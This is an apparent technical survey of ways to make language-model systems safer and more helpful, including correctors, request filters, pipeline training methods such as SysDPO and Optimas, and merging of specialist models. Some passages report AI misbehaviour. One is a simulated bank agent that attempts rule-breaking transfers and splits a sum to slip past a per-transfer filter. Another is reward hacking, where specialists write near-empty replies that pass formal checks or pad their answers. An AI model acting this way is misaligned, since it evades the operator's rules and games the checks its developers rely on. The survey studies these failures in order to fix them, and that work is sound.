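Ji and colleagues also compared a corrected Alpaca-7B with copies of Alpaca-7B they had fine-tuned end to end. The corrected model was 24.4% more helpful than the RLHF version and 49.1% more helpful than the DPO version. It was 21.9% more harmless than the RLHF version and about as harmless as the DPO version. The corrector also did better than both methods on three public preference datasets. But the corrected system runs two models of about the same size for every answer, so it needs much more computation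 to run than a single fine-tuned model. It saves computation in training, particularly for large models. Ji and colleagues estimate that applying DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 11 times the resources needed to train their 7-billion-parameter corrector.

A strong model can also revise its own answers. Prompting GPT-4 to criticise itself improved its helpfulness more than the 7-billion-parameter corrector did (26.6% against 17.5%), but improved its harmlessness less (15.3% against 26.9%).

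The team also found a pattern in the corrector's internal activity that controls how heavily it edits. Strengthening or weakening the pattern moved the output smoothly between a copy of the draft and a thorough rewrite. This lets a developer adjust how much the corrector edits, but not which parts of the draft it changes.

Developers can also use a corrector to produce training data. Ji and colleagues treated each corrected answer as preferred and its draft as rejected, then trained the original model on these pairs with RLHF or DPO. Over three rounds, the model became safer and more helpful, while ordinary rounds of RLHF or DPO improved only helpfulness. As with safety trained directly into a model, the result is a single network that runs without the corrector, so developers can no longer compare a draft with its correction.

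### Correcting one token at a time

With Aligner, the small model writes every word the user reads, however capable the large model is. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this design. Small correctors tend to repeat themselves and make poor use of long contexts, and a corrector may receive drafts unlike the ones it learned from. The user also has to wait for the whole draft before the corrected answer begins.

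The alternative is a small model called a Residual Aligner, which influences the large model's choice of each token. The method is based on importance sampling, a technique for drawing samples from one distribution and reweighting them to represent another. If P_M is the large model and Q is the small one, the probability of an answer in the combined system is:

P(y | x) = P_M(y | x) · Q(y | x) / Z(x)

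As in the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, Z(x) has too many terms to compute, so the developers apply the same rule to one token at a time. The large model proposes several candidates for the next token, the small model gives each a weight, and the system picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant has written "Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril is", and the large model gives "fine" a probability of 0.6, "risky" 0.3 and "common" 0.1. The small model gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03, and dividing each by their total gives 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11. "Risky" becomes the most likely word, but the large model's probabilities still affect the result, and they will determine most of the explanation that follows if the small model's probabilities are nearly even there.

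The token-by-token rule is in general only an approximation of the formula for whole answers, though the paper presents the two as equivalent. Two openings can look equally good when the models agree about how to continue one but disagree about how to continue the other, and only the formula for whole answers takes that difference into account.

The developers train the small model to give higher probability to good answers and, with a much smaller weight, lower probability to the large model's own answers. When they have preference data, they use the rejected answers in place of the large model's. They can then train the small model without running the large one, and attach it to different large models afterwards.

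The main test on preference data used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared each system's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the table gives win rates adjusted for length. The added modules had 1 billion parameters for Llama and 3 billion for Qwen.

| System | Llama 3.1 8B, helpful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Qwen2.5 14B, helpful | Qwen2.5 14B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
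| SFT | 58.6% | 65.3% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| SFT and Aligner | 50.5% | 48.9% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| SFT and Residual Aligner | 61.1% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| DPO | 68.0% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.4% |
| DPO and Aligner | 55.3% | 70.1% | 60.1% | 62.3% |
| DPO and Residual Aligner | 72.2% | 79.9% | 75.4% | 74.8% |

The Residual Aligner improved every score in the table, while Aligner lowered every one. Most of the improvements are small, and with about 300 test prompts some could be noise, although they are all in the same direction. On a general chat benchmark, the paper reports an average relative improvement of 20.0% over lightly trained models, but win rates rose by only about 1.3 points.

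The comparison may also be unfair to Aligner. The developers trained their own versions of it, and on this dataset they used rejected answers as the drafts and preferred answers as the corrections. A preferred answer is often an entirely different reply, whereas Ji and colleagues built their main dataset from revisions of the drafts.

The Residual Aligner is also harder to attach to other models than Aligner is. Aligner can correct any model that produces text, but the Residual Aligner must divide text into the same tokens as the large model, and the developer needs the large model's token probabilities. Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different vocabularies, so a module built for one does not work with the other.

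### What a filter's threshold trades

Most filters give each request or reply a risk score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Because harmful requests are usually rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 475 of the 500 harmful requests and 995 of the 99,500 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless.

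The developer can move the threshold. The table adds two invented settings to show what that might do.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.2%) | 400 | 100 | 199 | 67% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 475 | 25 | 995 | 32% |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 3%) | 495 | 5 | 2,985 | 14% |

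Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 75 more harmful requests but blocks 796 more harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops only 20 more harmful requests and blocks another 1,990 harmless ones, or about 100 for each. The strict setting makes sense only if the developer considers one missed harmful request worse than about 100 wrongful refusals. That might be true for instructions that could kill someone, but probably not for rude language.

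The threshold gives the developer precise control, because they can calculate the effects of a change from logged scores before making it. But it can also make the assistant less coherent: if two patients ask the same question in different words, and one request scores just above the threshold and the other just below, one patient gets an answer and the other a refusal. A filter that scores only requests also can't stop a bad answer to a harmless question. It would pass the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, and the user would still read "yes, that's fine".

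### Filters on current models

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for requests and replies, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used about one-fortieth as much computation as a baseline that ran one large classifier on every exchange.

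For 100,000 requests, these rates would mean 380 additional refusals with the first system and 50 refusals with the second, both far fewer than the 995 wrongful blocks in the example. The figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted refusals without establishing that each was a mistake, and its filters focus on a narrow range of content, mainly help with dangerous weapons. A pharmacy filter would have to judge everyday questions about doses and drug combinations, where harmful and harmless requests can look alike. Still, the results show that a separate filter no longer has to use much compute or refuse many requests, at least for a narrow task.

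### What a filter reveals and what it hides

If a harmful reply reaches a user, the developer can look up its score in the filter's log to diagnose the failure. A score just under the threshold suggests that the threshold is too high, while a score near zero suggests that the filter's training data lacked similar examples. The main model also failed by writing the reply, and the developer can fix the two faults separately.

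A corrector leaves similar evidence. If the draft included the kidney warning and the final answer does not, the corrector removed it. With the Residual Aligner, a developer can log the probabilities both models assigned to each candidate token, but there is no finished draft to compare with the answer.

A filter can also make a failing model look safe. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested language models in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tool for making transfers, but with the tool it often broke them, even on requests with no added pressure or complication.

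The researchers ran the agents under two kinds of enforcement. In one, the system blocked every prohibited transfer and recorded the attempt. In the other, it let prohibited transfers go through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of the runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of the runs without it. A developer who counted only completed violations in the runs with blocking would have found none and missed how often the model tried to break the rules.

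It is unclear why the two rates differ so much. Yu and colleagues say that enforcement stopped the remaining attempts, but the runs that produced the 41% figure had no blocking. The result also comes from one model and one kind of request in a simulation designed to provoke violations, so it is weak evidence of how often deployed agents break rules. Developers still have good reason to count blocked attempts as failures of the model and to watch whether they become more common after an update.

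A filter can also miss a violation that is spread across several actions. In one of the study's examples, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000, and the agent offered to make two transfers of $1,000 and then did so. A filter that checked only the size of each transfer would have passed both. The same can happen in a conversation if a filter reads one message at a time.

### Using a filter and a trained model together

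Developers can both train the model and add a separate module. In the 2025 results for the Residual Aligner, DPO on the whole model did better than SFT with the module on all four measures, and DPO with the module did best of all.

How much a filter adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the model. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's training leads it to refuse 80% of the 500 harmful requests, leaving 100. The filter misses 5% of harmful requests overall, or 25 of the 500. If it also misses 5% of the remaining 100, only 5 get through. But if the 25 requests it misses are all among those 100, then all 25 get through, as they would have with the filter alone.

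Errors on harmless requests also add up. If the model wrongly refuses 0.5% of them and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, the number of people wrongly turned away rises from 995 to almost 1,500. A developer who adds a filter to a cautious model may therefore want to relax one of the two.

The 2020 BlenderBot experiments give some evidence that different safeguards can catch different problems. On the provocative conversations, 87.2% of replies were safe with the standard safety filter, 73.3% with the topic filter, and 92.2% with both. Xu and colleagues concluded that the two filters had learned different things, which is plausible because the safety filter flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary messages about sensitive topics. A filter trained on a model's own refusals would be more likely to miss the same harmful requests that the model misses. Developers can check for this by running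 the model with and without the filter on the same harmful requests and counting how many get past both the model and the filter.

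## Experiments on pipelines of several models

Developers who add a filter or a corrector usually train it while the main model stays fixed. When they train several steps in a chain, they must choose whether to correct each step or to judge only the final answer and use that judgement to train all the steps.

### Asking users which step failed

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared these options for chatbots that search the internet. The Meta team asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from such a chatbot and collected 1,108 kinds of task, such as finding child-friendly resorts or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then worked through the tasks with a chatbot and judged each of its replies.

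The worker first said whether the reply was satisfactory and, if not, described what was wrong. They then chose one of four diagnoses. If the chatbot needed a better search query, the worker wrote one. If it should have made more use of relevant search results, the worker marked the passage it should have used. If the reply had some other fault, the worker rewrote it. The fourth option was that nothing was wrong. The chatbot then continued with any correction in place, so an early mistake did not spoil the rest of the conversation. The full dataset has more than 210,000 messages.

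The team trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, with about 2.7 billion parameters each. In BlenderBot 2, a separate small model writes the search query, and the main model reads the results and replies in one step. SeeKeR adds a step in which it writes out the relevant knowledge before composing a reply from it, so it has a separate output for each fault that workers could mark.

For final-answer feedback, the team fine-tuned the chatbots on the rewritten replies. For per-module feedback, they used the corrected queries to train query writing and the marked passages to train SeeKeR's knowledge step. BlenderBot 2 has no such step, so they trained it to produce the marked passage as an extra task, hoping this would also improve its replies. They also tried fine-tuning on the written complaints. They trained a small reward model on the judgements of whether replies were satisfactory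 and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies.

DIRECTOR, a method Arora and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds this judgement into the chatbot. It adds a second output layer that estimates how suitable each possible next token is, and the system chooses tokens by combining this estimate with the ordinary probability. For the best system, the team trained the ordinary output layer on the per-module corrections and the second layer on the binary judgements of whole replies.

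| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2, good replies | SeeKeR, good replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Rewritten final replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Per-module corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Binary judgements, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary judgements, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Per-module and binary, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Per-module feedback beat final-answer feedback by 4.5 points in SeeKeR and 1.7 points in BlenderBot 2. Xu and colleagues tested statistical significance only against the untrained chatbots, so these gaps, especially the smaller one, could be due to chance. Per-module feedback also supplied more data. In the first round of training data, workers corrected 5,179 queries, 6,875 uses of search results and 6,601 replies. Training on rewritten replies alone leaves out the corrections to queries and to uses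 of search results.

The workers' diagnoses of the trained chatbots give a more detailed picture.

| Chatbot and feedback | Query errors | Result-use errors | Other reply errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2, none | 12.1% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| BlenderBot 2, final replies | 11.6% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| BlenderBot 2, per-module | 8.4% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| SeeKeR, none | 11.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| SeeKeR, final replies | 11.1% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
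| SeeKeR, per-module | 8.6% | 10.5% | 12.2% |

Final-answer feedback mostly reduced errors in the reply and did little for the earlier steps. Per-module feedback reduced query errors in both chatbots, but in BlenderBot 2 errors in using search results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. One possible reason is that BlenderBot 2 had no knowledge step to train directly. Another is that workers could name only one fault per reply, so better queries may have exposed trouble with search results that bad queries had hidden. With DIRECTOR and both kinds of feedback, BlenderBot 2's errors in using search results fell to 16.1% while query errors stayed at 8.4%, so judgements of the whole reply seem to have reduced errors that the step-by-step corrections had not.

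### Why a preference for an answer says little about each step

Most preference data contain only final answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* why developers cannot simply turn such data into preferences for each step. They asked GPT-4 for three pictures of an increasingly angry cat. GPT-4 wrote a caption for each picture, and the image generator DALL-E drew it. In one attempt, the captions described a calm cat, a slightly irritated one and a very angry one. In another, the cats were slightly annoyed, angry and furious. The cat became steadily angrier in both sets of captions, and DALL-E followed them accurately, but only the second set of pictures showed a clear progression. A viewer would prefer the second set, although neither model had made an obvious mistake in the first.

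The value of one step's output depends on what the next step does with it. Suppose the pharmacy chain's search step can fetch either a short summary or a full drug leaflet, and the developer has two writer models, one trained on summaries and the other on leaflets. The table gives made-up probabilities of a good answer for each combination.

| | Writer trained on summaries | Writer trained on leaflets |
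|---|---|---|
| Search fetches a summary | 70% | 65% |
| Search fetches a leaflet | 40% | 90% |

The summary is the better search result for the first writer, and the leaflet is better for the second. A labeller who compared the two pages without knowing which writer was in use could not give a correct preference. If a developer starts with summaries and the first writer, changing either part alone makes the system worse, although changing both would raise the success rate to 90%.

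### SysDPO: one loss for the whole system

Wang and colleagues' method, SysDPO, extends DPO to systems like this. Of the 26 methods surveyed by Lee and colleagues, only two train on a DPO-style loss, and of those two, only SysDPO keeps the arrangement of components fixed.

It represents the system as a directed graph without loops. Each node is a piece of data (the request, an intermediate output or a final output), and arrows run to it from the data that a model used to produce it. The probability of a complete run is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a search step that produces y and a writer that produces the answer z:

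p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) · p₂(z | x, y)

SysDPO puts this product into the DPO loss in place of a single model's probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the system's implicit reward is the sum of its components' implicit rewards. If h₁ and h₂ are the implicit rewards of the search step and the writer, the loss for one comparison is:

−log σ([h₁(y⁺) + h₂(z⁺)] − [h₁(y⁻) + h₂(z⁻)])

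Here y⁺ and z⁺ come from the preferred run, and y⁻ and z⁻ from the rejected one. Although the models exchange only text, developers can minimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent, because the loss uses each model's probability for its own output and no gradient has to pass through the text between models.

The loss does not identify the step that caused a bad answer. If the rejected run fetched a good page but the writer misread it, training still lowers the probability of fetching that page relative to the page in the preferred run. Over many comparisons such mistakes can average out. If both runs fetched the same page, the terms for the search step cancel in the loss and training updates only the writer, so these pairs give cleaner feedback about the writer.

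SysDPO has two variants. SysDPO-Direct needs a dataset that records the intermediate outputs of both runs in each comparison. SysDPO-Sampling works with ordinary preference data, which contain only requests and final answers. The probability of a final answer is then a sum over every intermediate output that could have led to it. This sum is intractable, so the method approximates it with a few likely but distinct intermediate outputs and draws new ones after each update.

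Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO-Direct recovers the right preferences over final outputs if it has unlimited preference data and a reference policy that treats all outputs as equally likely. The proof also assumes that every combination of intermediate and final outputs could appear in the data. Real systems produce a much narrower range of combinations, so training may have little evidence about alternatives at the early steps.

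### Two tests of SysDPO

The first experiment repeated the cat task with other subjects. Llama 3 8B wrote three captions, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a picture from each. An existing image-scoring model gave each picture a score from 0 to 1 for an attribute such as brightness or coldness. With a₁, a₂ and a₃ as the three scores, the quality of a sequence was:

q = a₃ − a₁ − |a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2|

Three pictures with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give q = 0.6. If the middle picture scores 0.3 instead, the steps are uneven and q falls to 0.4. Wang and colleagues used q to label 6,000 comparisons, so the preferences came from a formula rather than from people.

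| Training | Average q | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 32% |
| None, best of four attempts | 0.16 | 67% |
| Image generator only | −0.03 | 38% |
| Language model only | 0.23 | 65% |
| Both together | 0.25 | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from the captions. Training the image generator as well added eight points to the share in the right order but only 0.02 to the average score. The experiment did not test training both models separately on the new task. Wang and colleagues treat the untrained system as the separately aligned one because Llama had already been instruction-tuned, but that tuning was unrelated to image sequences.

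The second experiment includes a fairer comparison. One copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat drafted an answer to each question, and a second copy revised it. In the separate version, each copy was trained by itself with ordinary DPO on the same preference dataset. For 193 test questions, a GPT-4-based judge compared the trained systems' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset and with those of the untrained, prompted system.

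| Training | Wins against the dataset's answers | Wins against the prompted system |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted system) | 12.8% | – |
| Each model separately | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| First model only, system-level loss | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Second model only, system-level loss | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both together, system-level loss | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Joint training beat separate training by 3.2 points on one measure and 9.1 on the other, or about 6 and 18 of the 193 questions. Even training the second model alone with the system-level loss beat training both separately. This suggests that separate training did worse because neither copy had been trained as part of the chain, but the test is too small to establish the size of the effect.

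### Optimas: a local reward for each step

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of feedback by using the score of the final result, called the global reward, to learn a separate local reward for each component. Whenever a component's local reward is higher for one output than for another, the first output must lead to at least as high a global reward on average, once the rest of the system has run.

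For example, Optimas would collect data for the search step by running the pharmacy chain up to the search and sampling two pages. It would then run the rest of the chain several times from each page and average the scores of the final answers. The page with the higher average is preferred, and a language model with a separate output for each component learns the local rewards from such pairs.

Optimas next picks a component at random and improves it against its local reward. It uses PPO to train a model's weights, and searches over alternative wordings for a prompt or over values for a setting such as the number of pages to fetch. It keeps the change only if the global reward rises on a small validation set. It then updates the local rewards with fresh data, because a change to one component can alter what the others should produce. In the pharmacy example, the search step's local reward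 would have to start favouring leaflets once the second writer was in place.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure reaches a point where no change to a single component would help, but this may not be the best system. In the pharmacy example, combining summaries with the first writer gives 70% and is such a point, so Optimas could stay there without finding the 90% combination. SysDPO updates both components together, so it avoids this obstacle, although gradient descent can also stop at a poor solution.

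They tested Optimas on five systems, each with its own measure of success.

| System | Before optimisation | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search (mean reciprocal rank) | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions needing several documents (F1) | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
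| Code generation (share passing tests) | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but for recommendation and coding their calculation does not use the highest competing score. Using that score for every system gives an average of about 10.6%. Some of the test sets are small. The recommendation test has 99 users, so the gain over the unoptimised system is three more correct predictions. The recommendation system is also the only one in which Optimas trained model weights. In the others it changed prompts, settings or the choice of model, so the results are better evidence about coordinating a chain than about preference training.

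### Training together or separately

*Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares joint and separate training more directly, using a system that answers questions about long conversations. One model extracts facts from the conversation, a second summarises the user's preferences, and a third finds the relevant memories and answers the question. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for three lengths of conversation, averaged over at least three runs.

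| Training | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| One model at a time | 57% | 61% | 59% |
| Together, rewarded for the final answer only | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Together, each rewarded for its own task only | 57% | 65% | 61% |
| Together, both rewards, uniform final reward | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Together, both rewards, adaptive shares | 64% | 70% | 66% |

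The complete method beat separate training by seven to nine points. Training the models together on the final answer alone gave only one to three of those points, and the rest came from combining local and final rewards. The Meta study, which used people's corrections instead of automatic rewards, also got its best results by combining feedback on the steps with a judgement of the whole.

The result concerns correct answers, not human preferences. The local rewards also depend on labels showing which parts of a conversation contain the evidence for an answer. A benchmark can supply these labels, but ordinary users don't. Mao and colleagues still show that joint training doesn't require a single network. Joint training reached 64% to 70% with separate networks, but only 59% to 60% when one network did all three jobs.

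These experiments only partly measure coherence. The picture-ordering task tests whether the steps produce a coherent sequence, and the two-model Qwen system tests whether a reviser can use a draft. In the Meta study, workers judged replies within a conversation, so they could mark a reply down for a contradiction, but the published figures do not list contradictions separately. None of the experiments tests consistency across different wordings of the same request.

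### Dividing the credit

Training several components on one result raises the problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each component contributed. *AEL* (2026), which describes an agent made of a planner, tools and a memory, defines several possible rules for this. Uniform credit gives each component an equal share. Structural credit is calculated from the log, for example from the fraction of retrieved memories that proved useful. Counterfactual credit is the drop in the result when a default version replaces the component. Shapley credit, which comes from game theory, averages a component's contribution over all combinations of the others.

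The pharmacy example shows how much these rules can disagree. Suppose the developer switches the search from summaries to leaflets and also changes the writer, which raises the success rate from 70% to 90%. Uniform credit gives each change 10 points. The counterfactual rule gives the search change 25 points, because the rate would be 65% without it, and the new writer 50, because the rate would be 40% without it. These credits total 75 points, although the rate rose by only 20. Shapley credit averages each change's effect over the two possible orders. The search change lowers the rate by 30 points if it comes first and raises it by 25 if it comes second, so it gets −2.5 points, and the new writer gets 22.5. These credits total the correct 20 points, but the search change gets negative credit even though the system cannot reach 90% without it.

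Shapley credit also takes much more computation as components are added, because it needs results for 4 combinations of two components, 8 of three and 1,024 of ten. Mao and colleagues use an estimate that takes less computation. It gives a model a larger share of the final reward if its local reward tends to be high in the same runs as the final one. This measures correlation, so the answering model may get credit in runs where it simply received better memories.

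*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports a similar interaction when training a planner that assigns work to other models. On one question-answering test, the baseline scored 47.00. The score rose to 47.60 when only the planner received credit, to 48.00 when only the workers did, and to 50.76 when both did. The joint gain of 3.76 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

The order in which developers add components can also affect how much of the improvement is credited to each. In *SCAD* (2026), which trains planning and execution models, a teacher's feedback on individual steps accounted for 62% of the total improvement on text tasks and 72% on tasks with images. However, the developers added this feedback first, and some of its gain might have been credited to the other components if they had added those earlier.

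### What the feedback costs

Per-module human feedback takes the most work from people. A worker in the Meta study had to judge the reply, choose a diagnosis and write or select a correction. Xu and colleagues warn that asking unpaid users for so much detail could put them off using the chatbot, and suggest that lighter feedback may suit public systems better. But the corrections can be reused to train later models. Meta used them to help train the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which gave good replies 64.8% of the time, although other conversational data also contributed.

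SysDPO-Sampling needs no new human feedback if a suitable preference dataset exists. Training the two small Qwen models took about 30 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. Optimas replaces human judgements of steps with repeated runs of the system. It used the equivalent of about 710 full runs per system, averaged over the five systems, slightly fewer than the two prompt-optimisation methods it was compared with. These runs take little human effort when a program can score the result. If people had to judge every final answer, even one comparison between two search results would require several judgements for each, so a developer would probably need a reward model for final answers first.

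### Tracing faults and replacing parts

When the pharmacy chain gives bad advice, Meta's kind of feedback provides the most direct diagnosis, because a person has looked at the query, the results and the reply and named a fault. The person can still be wrong, and the form allows only one fault per reply. SysDPO is much less useful for diagnosis because its loss gives a single judgement of the whole run. A developer can compute each component's implicit reward, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether a low reward points to the faulty step.

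Optimas falls between the two. Its local rewards can score a suspicious search result against an alternative, and on validation data the output they scored higher was the one with the higher expected global reward 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, picked the better output 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A general-purpose language model may therefore be unreliable for identifying which step of a chain went wrong. The local rewards also reproduce the biases of the global reward. In the document-search system, one local reward gave higher scores to short outputs because the final score measured word overlap with short reference answers.

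Joint training can also make components harder to replace. Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, jointly trained a reranker, which chooses among retrieved documents, and a generator, which writes the answer. Accuracy on the PopQA test was 71.3%, compared with 66.2% when they trained only the reranker and 66.5% when they trained only the generator. They did not test a combination of separately trained components. Restoring the original reranker lowered accuracy only to 70.1%, while restoring the original generator lowered it to 66.3%. When they moved the trained reranker into two other systems, it helped only slightly and sometimes made results worse. The generator had learned to work with imperfect rankings, which makes the system more robust but also reduces the benefit of a better reranker.

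Separately trained components do not avoid this problem entirely. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that improvements measured one stage at a time do not reliably add up in a complete pipeline. In one configuration, splitting questions into smaller ones scored 4.7 points above the sum of the separate effects, while expanding the search query scored 4.1 points below it. In *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026), combining independently trained rerankers improved both quality and speed, but the value of each still depended on the others in the pipeline. A developer who replaces the pharmacy chain's search step therefore has to test the whole pipeline again, even if the new step does better on its own.

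## Training reports on specialists combined into one model

DeepSeek-V4 and Motif 3 are each a single model rather than a pipeline, and their developers made each by combining specialist copies of one checkpoint. Several other teams described similar designs in 2026. These teams divided the weights by domain, whereas other researchers have trained small adapters that each carry a single value.

Most of the evidence comes from training reports, in which developers explain how they built a particular model. These reports often cover larger models than controlled experiments do, but many lack the joint-training baseline needed to show whether separate training helped. Such a baseline is a single network trained on all the domains at once, from the same starting point and with the same data.

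### Why one network struggles with several rewards

Adjusting the weights of several rewards used to train one network does not reliably resolve conflicts between them. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, ran into this problem while building a model for more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech, whose traffic is in Russian. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on a mixture of all their data. They then trained three copies with GRPO, each on a different reward, so that one specialised in following instructions, one in calling software functions and one in general conversation. The conversation specialist learned from a reward model trained on preference pairs.

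Each reward had a different flaw. The instruction-following specialist learned to write nearly empty replies that passed the formal checks. The function-calling reward favoured calling a function whenever the model was uncertain, and the conversation reward favoured long answers. Each specialist had its own reward, so the team could match each fault to its cause. They penalised instruction-following replies that scored worse than a stronger model's typical reply, added examples in which no function was relevant, and penalised length in conversation.

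The table compares the specialists with a merged model and with two models trained on all three rewards together. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Conversation | Instruction following | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After shared SFT | 66.0 | 78.7 | 58.2 |
| Conversation specialist | 70.7 | 77.3 | 55.6 |
| Instruction-following specialist | 64.3 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| Function-calling specialist | 62.7 | 78.4 | 66.7 |
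| Specialists merged | 69.6 | 79.9 | 66.0 |
| Joint training from the SFT model | 70.3 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Joint training from the conversation specialist | 70.5 | 78.6 | 65.3 |

Every specialist improved in its own domain, but five of the six scores outside those domains fell, some only slightly. Joint training from the SFT model left instruction following worse than before reinforcement learning. The jointly trained model also gained much less in function calling than the merged model did, but it was slightly better at conversation.

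Runs on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters showed the same conflict. Training on the two automatically checked rewards together raised instruction following from 73.1 to 80.1 but lowered English function calling from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the conversation reward restored function calling but lowered instruction following to 68.7. Mixing the domains had caused little trouble during SFT, so the conflict seems to come from the rewards rather than the variety of tasks.

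Joint training came close to the merged model on all three measures when it began from the conversation specialist, but that run needed 1.7 times the training budget of the other runs. Tsymboi and colleagues argue that joint training requires a delicate search for the right balance, which developers must repeat whenever they add a capability.

### Merging weights

The T-Tech team combined their specialists by weight merging. The simplest form of merging averages the corresponding weights of the specialists. The team used a variant that interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. This variant combines only two models at a time, so they first merged the instruction-following and function-calling specialists, then added the conversation specialist.

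Developers have to search for a good order and proportions in which to merge the specialists. Merging the instruction-following and conversation specialists first produced a final model that averaged 77.0 on instruction following, no better than joint training. Even with the best order, the merged model kept about nine tenths of the function-calling specialist's gain over the SFT model, but only about three tenths of the instruction-following specialist's. Developers can try different orders and proportions by testing the merged models, without further training.

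### Losing earlier skills

Later training can damage an earlier skill even when no reward penalises that skill, because the updates change weights the skill depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Safety is especially vulnerable because developers often use SFT examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, then train it with reinforcement learning on maths and code, where the rewards don't depend on whether it still refuses.

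In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) present BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), a method meant to avoid this. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model already post-trained for conversation and instruction following, and added maths, code, tool use and safety.

BAR uses a mixture-of-experts model to combine domains that developers have trained separately. Each layer of a standard language model has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sets how much each contributes to a given token. Developers usually choose this design so that a large model can run only some of its experts at a time.

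For each new domain, the team built a model with two experts. The anchor expert was a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward blocks. The domain expert started from the blocks of the pre-trained model, before any post-training, and was trained on the new skill. The maths and code experts went through mid-training (further pre-training on up to 50 billion tokens of text from their domain), then SFT and RLVR. The tool-use and safety experts had only SFT.

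The experts share the rest of the network, and the team unfroze these shared parts in stages. During mid-training they trained only the domain expert's blocks. In SFT they also trained the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, and in reinforcement learning they trained all the shared weights. Earlier modular methods for pre-training kept the shared parts frozen throughout. When the team froze all the shared weights, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its test instead of 46.4, because it could not learn the new tokens used in function calls. Maths reinforcement learning also made no progress.

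The team then put the anchor and the four domain experts side by side in one model and averaged the shared weights that had diverged. Finally, they trained only the router, keeping everything else frozen, on 5% of the SFT data, drawn from every domain.

### What BAR gained and lost

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with ordinary networks that they retrained on all the domains together. For one baseline they repeated only post-training, and for the other they repeated both mid-training and post-training. The overall score in the table includes tests of knowledge and reasoning.

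| Model | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
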